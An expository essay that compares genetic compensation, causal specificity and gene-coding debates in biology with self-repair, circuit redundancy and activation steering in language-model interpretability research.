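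Parts are redundant when more than one can do the same job. Compensation goes further, because the rest of the system changes in a way that makes up for the loss of a part. Redundancy does not require such a change. For example, zebrafish have two similar muscle genes, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. According to *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart*, a 2019 review, researchers could rescue fish that lacked *smyd1b* by artificially raising the expression of *smyd1a*, so the *smyd1a* protein can do the job. Without that intervention, *smyd1a* expression did not rise and the fish had diseased muscles.

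### A knockout milder than a knockdown

Compensation can make a complete loss less harmful than a partial one. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, studied *egfl7*, a zebrafish gene whose protein is part of the material around the cells that line blood vessels. They knocked the gene out by deleting four of its DNA letters, which left only a short, useless fragment of the protein. Although a few larvae (fewer than 5%) had brain haemorrhages, the fish otherwise looked normal and grew into fertile adults. A knockdown reduces the amount of protein made from a gene without altering the gene. When the researchers knocked down *egfl7* with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that sticks to the gene's RNA, the protein fell by about 80% and many embryos had severely malformed vessels.

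The evidence suggests that the morpholino did not damage vessels simply by poisoning the embryos. A poison should also have harmed knockout embryos, even though they had no normal protein left to lose. Rossi and colleagues injected the offspring of parents with one mutant copy each, then picked out 32 embryos with damaged vessels. By Mendel's laws, about 8 of any 32 offspring should have two mutant copies, but only 3 of the damaged embryos did. At half the dose, only 1 of 42 damaged embryos had two mutant copies. A second kind of knockdown, which interferes with copying the gene into RNA, also damaged the vessels.

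Of more than 6,000 proteins compared between knockout and normal embryos, only Emilin3a differed significantly. It shares an important section with the missing protein and was more than five times as abundant in the knockouts, but it did not rise significantly in the knockdowns. Injecting RNA for emilin proteins into knockdown embryos restored circulation in many of them.

Many mutations put a stop signal too early in a gene's RNA, and cells routinely destroy RNA with this fault. *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2019) reports that, for several zebrafish and mouse genes, this destruction led cells to express genes with similar sequences more strongly. Disabling the machinery that destroys faulty RNA prevented the increase in mutant fish, but giving them normal RNA for the missing protein did not, so the embryos were not responding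 to the protein's absence. Injecting normal embryos with RNA that lacked its protective cap, which cells quickly break down, also raised the expression of related genes.

If this explanation is right, deleting a whole gene should do more harm than deleting four letters of it, because a missing gene produces no RNA to destroy. Fish without any of *egfl7* did have pronounced vessel defects, and the activity of their emilin genes rose less. So whether losing the gene's protein visibly affects blood vessels depends on how researchers remove it.

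El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, identified a protein, ILF3, that links the breakdown of RNA outside the cell's nucleus to the activation of related genes inside it. This mechanism may not be universal. Biologists first reported compensation for a knocked-out gene in yeast, in 1969, according to El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017) in *Genetic compensation*. But *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, a 2026 study of wild yeast, found no sign that damaged RNA triggers compensation in yeast.

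### Self-repair in language models

A language model can compensate for the loss of a part within a single run, without any change to its weights. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training and might have trained a model to work without some of its parts.

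Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether later parts of a model compensate when a single attention head is removed. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the model's score for the correct next word. If later parts did not change their output, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models, but it was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

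Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before a transformer scores the possible next words, it divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so everything that remains counts for slightly more. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, including 0.5 from the head, and removing the head shrinks the divisor enough to raise the remaining 14.5 by 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair.

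Some of the compensation also comes from later neurons that normally cancel part of what an earlier head adds. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, together they add 0.3. When a researcher removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1, even though no other component has taken over the head's role.

The best-studied example is the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. Three heads do most of the copying of Mary's name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's score for the right name is normally 2.57 higher than its score for the wrong one, and that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight later "backup" heads does 1.9 times as much damage as removing each head separately does in total.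 *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation for removed heads to two heads that are not backups and that normally lower the scores for names.

### Two inferences that fail

Because of compensation and redundancy, a part can be involved in a trait even if removing it has no effect. Someone who studied only the *egfl7* knockouts might have concluded that the gene has nothing to do with blood vessels, and someone who removed only the three main name-copying heads might have thought them unimportant. If either of two parts is enough for a trait, testing each by removing it alone would lead to the false conclusion that neither is involved.

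The opposite inference, that a trait is located in a part because removing the part had a large effect, is no safer. If both parts are needed, it places the whole trait in A and the whole trait in B. It can also mislead when removing one part disrupts another. In 2015, Timothy Otchy and colleagues reported that zebra finches' song broke down when they suddenly silenced a brain region but recovered after they destroyed it. Their recordings showed that silencing the region disturbed activity in HVC, an area further along the pathway that controls song. After permanent damage, HVC's activity returned to normal within days, and so did the song. Similarly, temporarily inactivating the motor cortex in rats disrupted a learned movement, although rats can recover the skill after permanent damage to the same area.

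Most ablations in language models are closer to the sudden silencing. Later parts of the model can react to the change within the run, but their weights have no time to adjust. Setting an activation to zero can therefore disrupt other parts of the model, as with the neuron that always outputs 3. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can put a model into internal states that no real text would produce, and that some apparent self-repair may be a by-product of this.

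### Many circuits for one behaviour

Some researchers look for a set of parts that is enough to produce the behaviour, so that they don't rely on the effect of removing any one part. But more than one set may be enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then listed the smaller networks contained within it and found 85 that could do the whole task alone without mistakes.

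Méloux and colleagues also asked what the neurons in these circuits were computing. They interpreted the neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", and found 25 explanations that each matched the activations exactly.

In another experiment, researchers started from two algorithms for computing "exclusive or" and looked for each in the network. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the two are not both 1. The other checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The researchers swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network used that algorithm. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and together they could be matched to the neurons in 159 ways.

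This small network proves that perfect scores on these tests don't guarantee a unique explanation, but we can't infer from it how many rival explanations a language model would allow. One response that Méloux and colleagues consider is to accept several explanations, as long as each makes correct predictions or lets people control the network. That may be good enough for an engineer, but it weakens the claim that one particular circuit encodes the behaviour.

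A circuit that can produce a behaviour alone is better evidence if disabling it also makes the behaviour disappear. Méloux and colleagues chose their 85 circuits because they could do the task alone, so the rest of the network might still be able to do it without them. The neurons that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity, so the remaining neurons of that kind could not do the task by themselves. But a different set that shares some of those neurons might also pass both tests.

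### Better tests and their cost

The most direct test for redundancy is to remove parts together. In mice, a region on each side of the brain is active while the animal prepares a movement. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced the region on one side, and its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the silencing. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before it was time to move. Together, the two results show that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone would not have established.

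Testing every combination of parts for interactions is difficult because there are so many. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three, and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size. The roughly 460,000 neurons in Arora and colleagues' study make over 100 billion pairs. Geneticists have tested most pairs of genes in yeast, a simple organism. In 2016 Michael Costanzo and colleagues reported on more than 23 million double mutants of yeast and found about 900,000 interactions. Nobody could do the same with people, or test every set of three genes even in yeast.

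Gong and colleagues reduce the number of measurements by testing only for interactions with parts already known to matter. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head, once in the intact model and once after removing the known heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. For the name-copying circuit, this takes two measurements for each of 141 heads. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead began by removing three other heads that did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The method can miss redundancy that doesn't involve the known heads.

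Removing a part by degrees can show whether a later part is a spare that switches on or a brake that eases off. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, did this in four language models that had to judge whether statements were true. They found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer, then moved those neurons in steps from their normal values to the values they would have had for the opposite statement. A spare should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then start to contribute. A brake should ease off in proportion, following a straight line:

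contribution of the later part = c + γλ

where c is a constant and λ is the strength of the remaining signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed). If γ is negative, the later part works against the signal.

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later neurons and directions. Of these, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three strengths predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of the range. They conclude that self-repair is mostly the release of opposition that was already present. The evidence is good for the parts they tested, but they chose those parts for their connection with words for true and false, and the lines hold only between the normal and the fully reversed signal.

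One study of GPT-2's name-copying circuit found that seven of the ten heads it could test were brakes. Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads in the same circuit as dormant. One way to check a particular head is to remove it while the main heads are still working. The model's score should improve if the head is a brake and stay the same if it is dormant. Testing by degrees takes several runs, while an ordinary ablation takes one, and Ahmad and colleagues' version also needs pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true.

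Researchers can also predict what should happen between the part and the trait, as Hu and colleagues recommend. If the backup heads make up for the missing ones, holding the backups at their normal outputs should prevent the repair. Gong and colleagues tried this after removing the main heads, and the lead of the right name over the wrong one fell sharply. In the zebrafish work, the rise in emilin proteins similarly accounted for the knockouts' otherwise puzzling vessels. Tests like these require either a specific idea of what compensates for what or a very wide search. Rossi and colleagues had to measure thousands of proteins to find one that compensates for *egfl7*, and they expect that other, still unidentified genes also help to compensate for it.

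## Specific causes and switches

Two parts can both be necessary for a trait but give very different kinds of control over it. The philosopher James Woodward compares a radio's on/off switch with its tuning dial. The switch only determines whether there is any sound, while the dial determines which station we hear. Causal specificity is the degree to which different settings of a cause produce different values of the effect, so the dial is the more specific cause.

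Woodward's full definition of causal specificity requires the cause and the effect to each have many possible states. Each state of the cause should lead to only one state of the effect, and few states of the cause should lead to the same effect state. Together, the states of the cause should produce most of the states the effect can have. The closer a cause comes to a perfect one-to-one match with its effect, the more specific it is. *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* (Ferreira Ruiz, 2021) compares this definition with several others.

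### DNA and the enzyme that reads it

In 2007 another philosopher, Kenneth Waters, applied this idea to genes. To make RNA, a cell needs a stretch of DNA and an enzyme, RNA polymerase, to copy it. The DNA is like the dial, because changing its letters can produce a huge variety of RNA molecules and, through the genetic code, of proteins. Changing the polymerase mostly slows or stops production, so it is more like the switch.

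Waters also distinguishes causes that actually vary from causes that could vary but don't. Planer and Pain (2024), in *Expanding the causal menu*, illustrate this with a fire started by striking a match under a pile of wood. The fire needs both the match and oxygen, but the oxygen was there all along, so only the match explains why the fire started when it did. Waters would call striking the match the actual difference-maker and oxygen a potential one. In a typical cell, polymerase is like the oxygen, because it is present whichever RNA the cell makes. In a network, the neuron that always outputs 3 is also only a potential difference-maker.

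Which causes actually vary depends on the comparison. DNA varies between people but hardly at all between one person's cells. Similarly, weights vary between models, but one model uses the same weights in all its conversations, so differences between its answers come from the prompts and from chance. Two models can answer the same prompt differently because of their weights.

### Measuring specificity in bits

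Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a way to put a number on specificity. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If an effect has possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H(E) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Two equally likely values give 1 bit, four give 2 and eight give 3. The specificity of a cause C for an effect E is then

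specificity = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

H(E) is our uncertainty about the effect before we know how an experimenter has set the cause, and H(E | Ĉ) is the average uncertainty left once we know. The difference between them is the mutual information between the imposed setting and the effect. The hat on the C means that the experimenter imposes the settings instead of observing them, so the difference is zero for a part that merely correlates with a trait.

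Suppose a radio is on and its dial has eight equally likely settings, each with its own station. Before we know the setting, our uncertainty about the station is 3 bits. Knowing the setting reduces this to zero, so the dial has 3 bits of specificity. An on/off switch has at most 1 bit, because learning which of two positions it is in cannot remove more uncertainty than that.

The OpenAI researchers fixed their sentiment neuron at either a positive or a negative value, so they could have shown at most 1 bit of control over tone. With eight values, they might have found up to 3 bits. But if four of the eight produced the same praise and the other four the same complaints, the result would still be 1 bit, and the neuron would be acting as a switch.

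### The choice of settings

A tuning dial has no effect when the radio is off. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, calculates that if the radio is on half the time, the eight-station dial has only 1.5 bits of specificity on average. The same calculation gives the following results for other cases.

| How often the radio is on | Specificity of the dial | Specificity of the switch |
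|---|---|---|
| Always | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| 90% of the time | 2.7 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Half the time | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 10% of the time | 0.3 bits | 0.47 bits |

The radio's wiring is the same in every row, but in the last row the switch is more specific than the dial. Griffiths and colleagues accept that specificity is not well defined until one chooses probabilities for the settings of the cause.

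Whether a gene's DNA or its splicing is the more specific cause can depend on which variation is counted. A stretch of 1,000 DNA letters could have 4¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences, each with its own RNA, so the DNA would have 2,000 bits of specificity if all of them were equally likely. If a population has only two alleles of a gene, the figure is at most 1 bit, and among the cells of one body, where the sequence barely varies, it is close to zero. Splicing, the cutting and joining of a gene's RNA, can in principle produce 38,016 versions of the protein from the fruit-fly gene *Dscam1*. That is about 15 bits if all are equally likely, which is far less than 2,000 but far more than 1.

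Griffiths and colleagues used their measure to argue that splicing can be nearly as specific as DNA. Marcel Weber used the same measure to argue that DNA is always more specific, and his *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* defends the practice of singling out genes. Ferreira Ruiz traces the disagreement to the range of variation each side considers and to how each defines the DNA variable. Both sides could be right, because they may be answering different questions. The full range of possible sequences matters for how proteins could change during evolution, while splicing matters more for how one fly's cells make different proteins from the same gene.

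Ferreira Ruiz's more basic objection is that specificity combines two independent things: how many options there are, and how neatly the cause's options match the effect's. A radio dial with 20 positions has 4.3 bits of specificity if each position has its own station. If instead 12 positions play the same programme, three share another, and the other five each play something different, it has 1.9 bits. A dial with four positions, each with its own station, has 2 bits. The last two dials therefore have almost the same specificity, although one has many options that overlap and the other has few options that match perfectly.

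A light switch is among the least specific causes if specificity means having many settings, and among the most specific if it means that each setting produces its own result. Ferreira Ruiz concludes that we can either rate causes on these two properties separately or accept that some pairs of causes can't be ranked. For a claim about a neuron, it seems best to report both how many settings the experimenter tried and how many distinguishable results those settings produced.

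### The parity thesis

Philosophers of biology care about specificity largely because they disagree about whether genes are special causes. Supporters of Developmental Systems Theory, which treats an organism's development as the joint result of many resources, defend a parity thesis. Almost everyone accepts its first two claims, that traits have many causes and that no single cause is sufficient. The controversial claim is that genes do not differ fundamentally from the other causes. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez quote a well-known statement of this claim by Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray, who compare genes with the contents of the mother's egg and with a child's exposure to language, and write that the role of genes is "no more unique than the role of many other factors".

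Griffiths and another colleague object to treating the practical differences between causes as a deep division between genes and everything else. The thesis does not imply that all causes matter equally, or that DNA and a mother's care do the same thing. They called that version a parody.

Waters replied that the many causes of a trait need not all be of the same kind. DNA actually varies and has highly specific effects on RNA. Neither is true of polymerase, so a biologist who singles out DNA is responding to a real difference. This is a good reply for RNA, but *Causal selection in context* (2025) argues that it does not explain why biologists single out genes when they study traits further from the DNA.

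One of its examples is an experiment in which the ecologists Nancy Schoeppner and Rick Relyea raised wood-frog tadpoles with different densities of predators. Small increases in density produced correspondingly small changes in the tadpoles' bodies, so predators can be a specific cause of body size. Another example is phenylketonuria, whose symptoms vary finely in severity with how much phenylalanine a patient eats, and much less regularly with which mutation the patient has. Diet is therefore the more specific cause, yet people call phenylketonuria a genetic disease.

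A third example is Huntington's disease, which the paper treats as genetic but not specific, because both the mutation and the disease are either present or absent. This example is weaker because the gene has some fine control over when the disease begins. The mutation is a repeated run of three DNA letters, and people with more repeats tend to develop symptoms earlier.

Specificity therefore gives an objective way to distinguish causes, but it does not place all genes in the same category. Waters has since written that explanations of this kind apply only to effects close to DNA within the cell.

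In language models, too, the most specific cause may not be the part we want to single out. A prompt can be worded in a vast number of ways, and different wordings produce different answers, so the prompt is probably a more specific cause of the answer than any one neuron. But the prompt "Write a sonnet about rain" does not contain the rules for writing sonnets, so the model must have learned them already.

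### Triggers and instructions

Embryologists draw a similar distinction between instructive causes, which supply the details of what develops, and permissive causes, which trigger something the cells could already do. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a small cluster of cells into a salamander embryo, which then grew a second head. Biologists at first thought the transplanted cells were instructing the tissue around them. According to Calcott, further experiments showed that the tissue could already form the new structures and that the transplant had only triggered their growth.

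Woodward suggested that permissive causes might just be the less specific ones. Calcott tested this on a simulated box, in which a ball drops through one of two slots, bounces past rows of pins and lands in one of four buckets. Averaged over all 3,306,664 possible layouts of the pins, the choice of slot had 0.67 bits of specificity for where the ball landed. The layout of the pins had 0.26 bits, so by Woodward's suggestion the slots would be the more instructive cause.

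But the pins determine how much control the slots have. In one layout, every ball from the left slot lands in the second bucket and every ball from the right slot in the third, so the slots are a reliable switch. In another layout, every ball lands in the third bucket, and the slots make no difference. Calcott therefore measured how specific the pins are for a different effect, the *pattern* that links slots to buckets. The pins have about 8.2 bits of specificity for that effect, as much as a dial with nearly 300 stations.

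In Calcott's box, the slots stand for a chemical signal in the embryo, and the pins for the DNA that regulates how cells respond to it. Calcott concludes that regulatory DNA may be highly specific for how cells respond to signals, though that falls short of being specific for the finished trait. Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, objects that Calcott misdescribes Woodward's idea of specificity. Calcott replies in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes* that Bourrat gives no good reason to think the alternative measure captures what biologists are interested in. Whichever measure is better, the box shows that one part can reliably switch an outcome on while other parts determine what the outcome is.

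### Eyes on legs and wings

The best-known genetic switch of this kind is *eyeless*, a fruit-fly gene named after the defect it causes when faulty. Its protein regulates other genes. Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995), in *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene*, turned it on in parts of the larva where it is normally off. They used GAL4, a yeast protein that activates any gene with a matching binding site in front of it. One group of flies made GAL4 in the tissues that become wings, legs and antennae. They bred these with flies that carried an extra copy of *eyeless* behind such a binding site, so in the offspring *eyeless* was active wherever GAL4 was present.

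The flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. Every fly of the main line grew them at the temperature where GAL4 worked properly. One eye on a wing had about 350 facets, compared with roughly 800 in a normal eye. The extra eyes contained the full set of light-sensing cells. Early evidence suggested that these cells responded electrically to light, but Halder and colleagues did not know whether the cells connected to the right parts of the brain.

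One estimate is that building a fly's eye involves more than 2,500 genes. It was based on an assumed total of at least 17,000 genes and on earlier work in which about 15% of a large sample of genetic markers were active in the developing eye. Geneticists now count about 14,000 protein-coding genes in the fly, which would lower the estimate to around 2,100. Some of those genes may be active in the eye without helping to build it, but *eyeless* is still clearly one gene among a great many.

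Halder and colleagues also put the mouse version of the gene, *Pax6*, into flies. It produced extra eyes too, and they were fly eyes, with facets and bristles. The mouse protein activated the fly's own genes, which determined what kind of eye developed. If the gene contained the design of an eye, one would expect the mouse version to produce something more like a mouse's eye.

*Eyeless* is not a pure on/off switch. In one line of flies, a low level of GAL4 in a small spot on the wing produced red pigment but no facets. But nobody has shown that adjusting the gene's activity can control the number, shape and colour of the facets separately, as one would expect if its level of activity determined the details of the eye's design.

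Later work suggests that the 1995 paper overstates the role of *eyeless* by calling it the master control gene for the eye. *Deep Diversity* (2022), a review of how eyes vary across animals, notes that several other genes can also produce extra eyes when researchers turn them on in the wrong place. These genes activate one another, so turning on one may activate the whole network. *Development and patterning of a highly versatile visual system in spiders* (2025) found no direct evidence that *Pax6* is a master control gene in spiders, because its activity did not clearly overlap with the places where the eyes form.

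The effect of genes like *eyeless* also depends on the surrounding tissue. *The morphogen Decapentaplegic employs a two-tier mechanism* (2016) reports that activating *eyeless* across a wide area of the developing wing produced light-sensing cells only in a narrow zone, which seemed to match high levels of another signal. In vertebrates, according to *Posterior eyespots in larval chitons have a molecular identity* (2015), one such gene produces extra eye tissue only close to the normal eyes, and producing it elsewhere takes a combination of genes. If *eyeless* has no effect in some tissue, that isn't evidence that the fly lacks the genes for building an eye.

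### Steering a language model

The closest counterpart in a neural network is steering, which means adding a direction v to the model's activations at some strength α. Researchers often find v by writing pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest, such as flattering and frank replies to the same poem, and averaging the differences between the activations they produce. They can also use a feature from a sparse autoencoder as v.

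In the most famous case, from 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it. When they fixed the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly offered the public a version of the model with the feature turned up, and it mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects.

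This showed that the feature had a strong and recognisable effect, but not that it contained all the model's information about the bridge, such as its colour, its length and the fog around it. The model had learned these facts in training and could produce them without steering. Turning up one feature may only have made the model use them at the wrong time, much as *eyeless* made wing cells use the fly's genes for building eyes.

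Researchers have since steered models in many other ways, including towards character traits. They found that in several models, refusing requests depended largely on a single direction, though later evidence indicates that more are involved.

A steering vector that works on some inputs may have a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on others, according to a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). An average over many prompts can hide this. For example, if a vector makes 70 answers out of 100 more cautious and the other 30 less cautious by the same amount, the average effect is still positive.

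Activation steering also tends to change more than the intended behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affected others, using 67 behaviours in three open models, and found widespread side effects. These were often asymmetric, so steering towards one behaviour might promote a second, while steering towards the second suppressed the first.

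Overlap between directions cannot explain this asymmetry. Suppose that each behaviour has a direction of length 1, and that steering affects other behaviours only where their directions overlap. Adding αu then changes the reading of v by α(u·v), and adding αv changes the reading of u by the same amount, so the two side effects must have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, the behaviours are not just readings of the directions used to steer them, and the later parts of the network probably respond differently to each added vector.

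The study also found that researchers can forecast, before they steer, which side effects will be largest and whether steering will promote or suppress each behaviour. That makes steering more useful, but a steering vector with predictable effects can still have many of them, and its name usually describes only the one its makers were looking for. The gene *eyeless* also has effects that its name doesn't describe. The wing with the large extra eye was smaller than normal and had disturbed veins, and flies that completely lack the gene die, which losing their eyes alone would not cause.

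### What a working switch shows

If a simple trigger produces a complicated trait, the system probably already contained most of what the trait requires. An extra eye on a fly's leg is good evidence that cells in the leg have the genes to build eyes. Similarly, fluent, detailed and accurate text about a bridge is good evidence that the model has learned about the bridge. Neither result shows that the part the researcher switched on contains the instructions for building an eye or the knowledge about the bridge.

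A high specificity score would not show that a component encodes a trait. A jukebox with 100 buttons, each for a different song, gives 6.6 bits of control over which song plays, but the songs are stored on the records. Steering a model can work the same way. Changing the strength of one vector may do little more than make a topic more or less prominent, while choosing among eight vectors for eight topics gives up to 3 bits of control over what the model writes about. In flies, activating *eyeless* in the tissue that becomes an antenna can produce an eye there, and activating another regulatory gene, *Antennapedia*, can produce a leg. The choice of gene determines which organ develops, but the details of both organs depend on many other genes.

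The trigger might still contain some of the content. A steering vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 65,536 bits, enough for a fair amount of detail. *Eyeless* is also a long gene, but it probably does not contain the design of the eye, because Halder and colleagues used a mouse gene in its place and still got a fly's eye.

A similar test in a language model could change the content and keep the trigger. Researchers can edit a model's weights to change its answer to a factual question. Suppose they edited one to answer that the Golden Gate Bridge is green, checked that answer without steering, and then added the original bridge vector. If the steered model described itself as a green bridge, the colour would be coming from the weights rather than the vector. If it described itself as orange, either the vector carried the colour or the edit had missed another copy of the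 fact.

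## Coding and representing

People who say that genes *code for* a trait usually think of genes as holding the trait's specification, the way a record holds a song, rather than just selecting it, the way a jukebox button does. They must mean more than that genes help to cause the trait or can be used to predict it, because the same is true of many things that nobody would call a code. For example, the temperature of an alligator's nest affects the sex of the young (within a certain range, cooler eggs become females and warmer ones males), but heat does not code for maleness.

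*On the Theoretical Role of "Genetic Coding"* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) gives an example of how easily people move from saying that genes cause a trait to saying that genes code for it. Frank Sulloway, a historian of science, wrote that researchers believe in genes that code for altruism because traits such as empathy are moderately heritable. If the research had linked cooperation to upbringing instead, nobody would have concluded that upbringing codes for it.

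### What the genetic code explains

Godfrey-Smith thinks that genes do code for something, though not for traits. The argument has four premises:

1. Biologists should say that genes code for something only where this helps to explain a biological process.
2. It helps to explain how cells put amino acids in the right order to make a protein.
3. That explanation depends on a template and on a combinatorial, chemically arbitrary rule that links parts of the template to amino acids.
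4. Nothing further along the path from gene to trait fits the same description.

It follows that genes code for the amino-acid sequences of proteins and not for traits.

In the first half of the twentieth century, biologists did not know how cells put the amino acids of a protein in order. Enzymes carry out most of the chemistry in a cell, but explaining the order by enzymes leads to a regress, because enzymes are themselves proteins and something would have to order their amino acids too. A template avoids this regress because amino acids can line up along it before the cell joins them. Biologists eventually found that DNA is the template for RNA, and RNA is the template for the protein. Small molecules called transfer RNAs act as adaptors, with one end binding to a triplet of RNA letters and the other carrying an amino acid.

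The rule is combinatorial because a triplet specifies the same amino acid whatever its neighbours are, so one can work out the whole chain triplet by triplet. The sickle-cell mutation changes one triplet from GAG to GUG, which replaces the amino acid glutamic acid with valine and leaves the rest of the chain alone. The rule is arbitrary because nothing in the chemistry of valine ties it to GUG. The link depends on the transfer RNAs and on the enzymes that load them with amino acids. Human mitochondria have their own transfer RNAs, and UGA adds the amino acid tryptophan there but ends the chain elsewhere in the cell.

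Once the amino acids are in order, physical forces fold the chain, and Godfrey-Smith does not count even the folded shape as coded for. Traits such as camouflage or a tendency to cooperate are much further removed from the DNA, because they develop through many interactions between proteins, cells and surroundings. No table matches parts of the DNA to parts of these traits.

Godfrey-Smith argues that a gene can reliably cause a trait without coding for it, because some of a message's effects are not part of its content. For example, if you order an extra-large pizza knowing that this will make the delivery late, you cause the delay, but the delay isn't part of your order.

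A thought experiment supports the fourth premise. Before biologists knew what DNA did, some of them speculated that proteins might be templates for themselves. If they had been right, the cell's nucleus would hold a sample of every protein and copy it. There would be no genetic code, since a sample of a protein is not a description of it. But once each protein was made, development could go on almost exactly as it does now. Some traits would still appear reliably in every generation, and others would vary with the environment. The code therefore seems to explain how proteins are made, but nothing about the later steps in making a body.

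The third premise is less precise than it looks. In *Information in Biology* (2007), Godfrey-Smith concedes that any cause can seem arbitrarily related to its effect if one skips the links between them. For example, ordinary chemistry explains why a transfer RNA binds to another molecule each time it does so. The first premise is also open to challenge, because it makes what genes code for depend on what biologists find useful to say. Godfrey-Smith grants that one could describe protein synthesis in terms of templates, without mentioning a code. Someone with a different theory of what makes something a message might accept that genes carry messages about traits.

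### Extending the code to traits

In 2000 the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith proposed a theory of how genes carry information about traits. It distinguishes two kinds of information. In the first sense, which the mathematician Claude Shannon made precise, one thing carries information about another if the two are correlated, as smoke is with fire. Genes carry this kind of information about traits, but so does the temperature of an alligator's nest, which affects the sex of the hatchlings, and traits also carry it about genes. The second kind is the information in an ordinary message, which, unlike a correlation, can be false or, if it is an instruction, go unfulfilled. Maynard Smith held that genes carry information in this second sense because natural selection shaped them to have certain effects. If selection favoured a gene because it thickened the coat, the gene carries an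 instruction for a thick coat, even in an animal that fails to grow one.

Godfrey-Smith finds this view attractive because most features of the environment would carry only the weaker kind of information. But selection also shaped legs for walking, and legs don't represent walking, so something besides having a purpose must make genes into messages. At one point Maynard Smith appealed to the arbitrariness of the genetic code, but the code covers only the step from RNA to protein, so it gives no reason to think that genes carry messages about traits such as coats.

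Wheeler (2007), in *Traits, Genes, and Coding*, argues that coding also requires a producer that writes the message and a consumer that reads it, though neither has to understand it. This rules out some arbitrary causes, such as the longer days that make a plant flower. The plant could have responded to that cue in many other ways, but nothing has written a message into the length of the day. In protein synthesis, the producer is the machinery that copies DNA into RNA and splices the RNA, and the consumer is the machinery that reads the RNA and builds the protein. Wheeler therefore concludes that RNA codes for proteins but DNA does not, because no comparable machinery writes the DNA.

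Maynard Smith compared the step from DNA to RNA to an operator who turns words into Morse code, with natural selection as the author of the words. Wheeler replies that splicing often makes several different messages out of one, which an operator who only converts a message does not do. Many biologists would call splicing a detail that doesn't change the basic account. Whether they are right affects which molecule has the code, but not whether the code extends to traits.

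Wheeler thinks the pizza example shows less than Godfrey-Smith supposes. It shows that some effects of a message are not part of its content, so we need a way to tell which ones are. Counting the usual effects won't work, because the late delivery is a usual effect. Counting the effects that selection favoured has a different problem. Suppose a gene for blue eyes, which bring no advantage, sits next to a gene for a thick coat on the same chromosome. In a cold climate both genes spread, but only because of the coat. By this rule the coat gene codes for a coat, while the eye gene codes for nothing beyond its protein, even though both affect the body in the same sort of way.

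Wheeler finds this result uncomfortable and concludes that, until someone finds a better rule, we should assume that genes code for nothing beyond proteins. A follower of Maynard Smith could accept the result, since the two genes do have different histories. But then nobody could discover what a gene codes for by studying how it works in a living animal.

### A genome that encodes the whole

Mitchell and Cheney agree that a gene is a blueprint only for its protein, but they still think the genome encodes the form of the organism. They compare this encoding to a variational autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow middle layer. The first half, the encoder, compresses a picture of a horse into a short list of numbers, and the second half, the decoder, rebuilds a picture from the list. After training on pictures of many horses, the decoder can turn new lists into pictures of new horses. In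 the analogy, the genome is the list, evolution is the encoder that has compiled it over many generations, and the developing embryo is the decoder.

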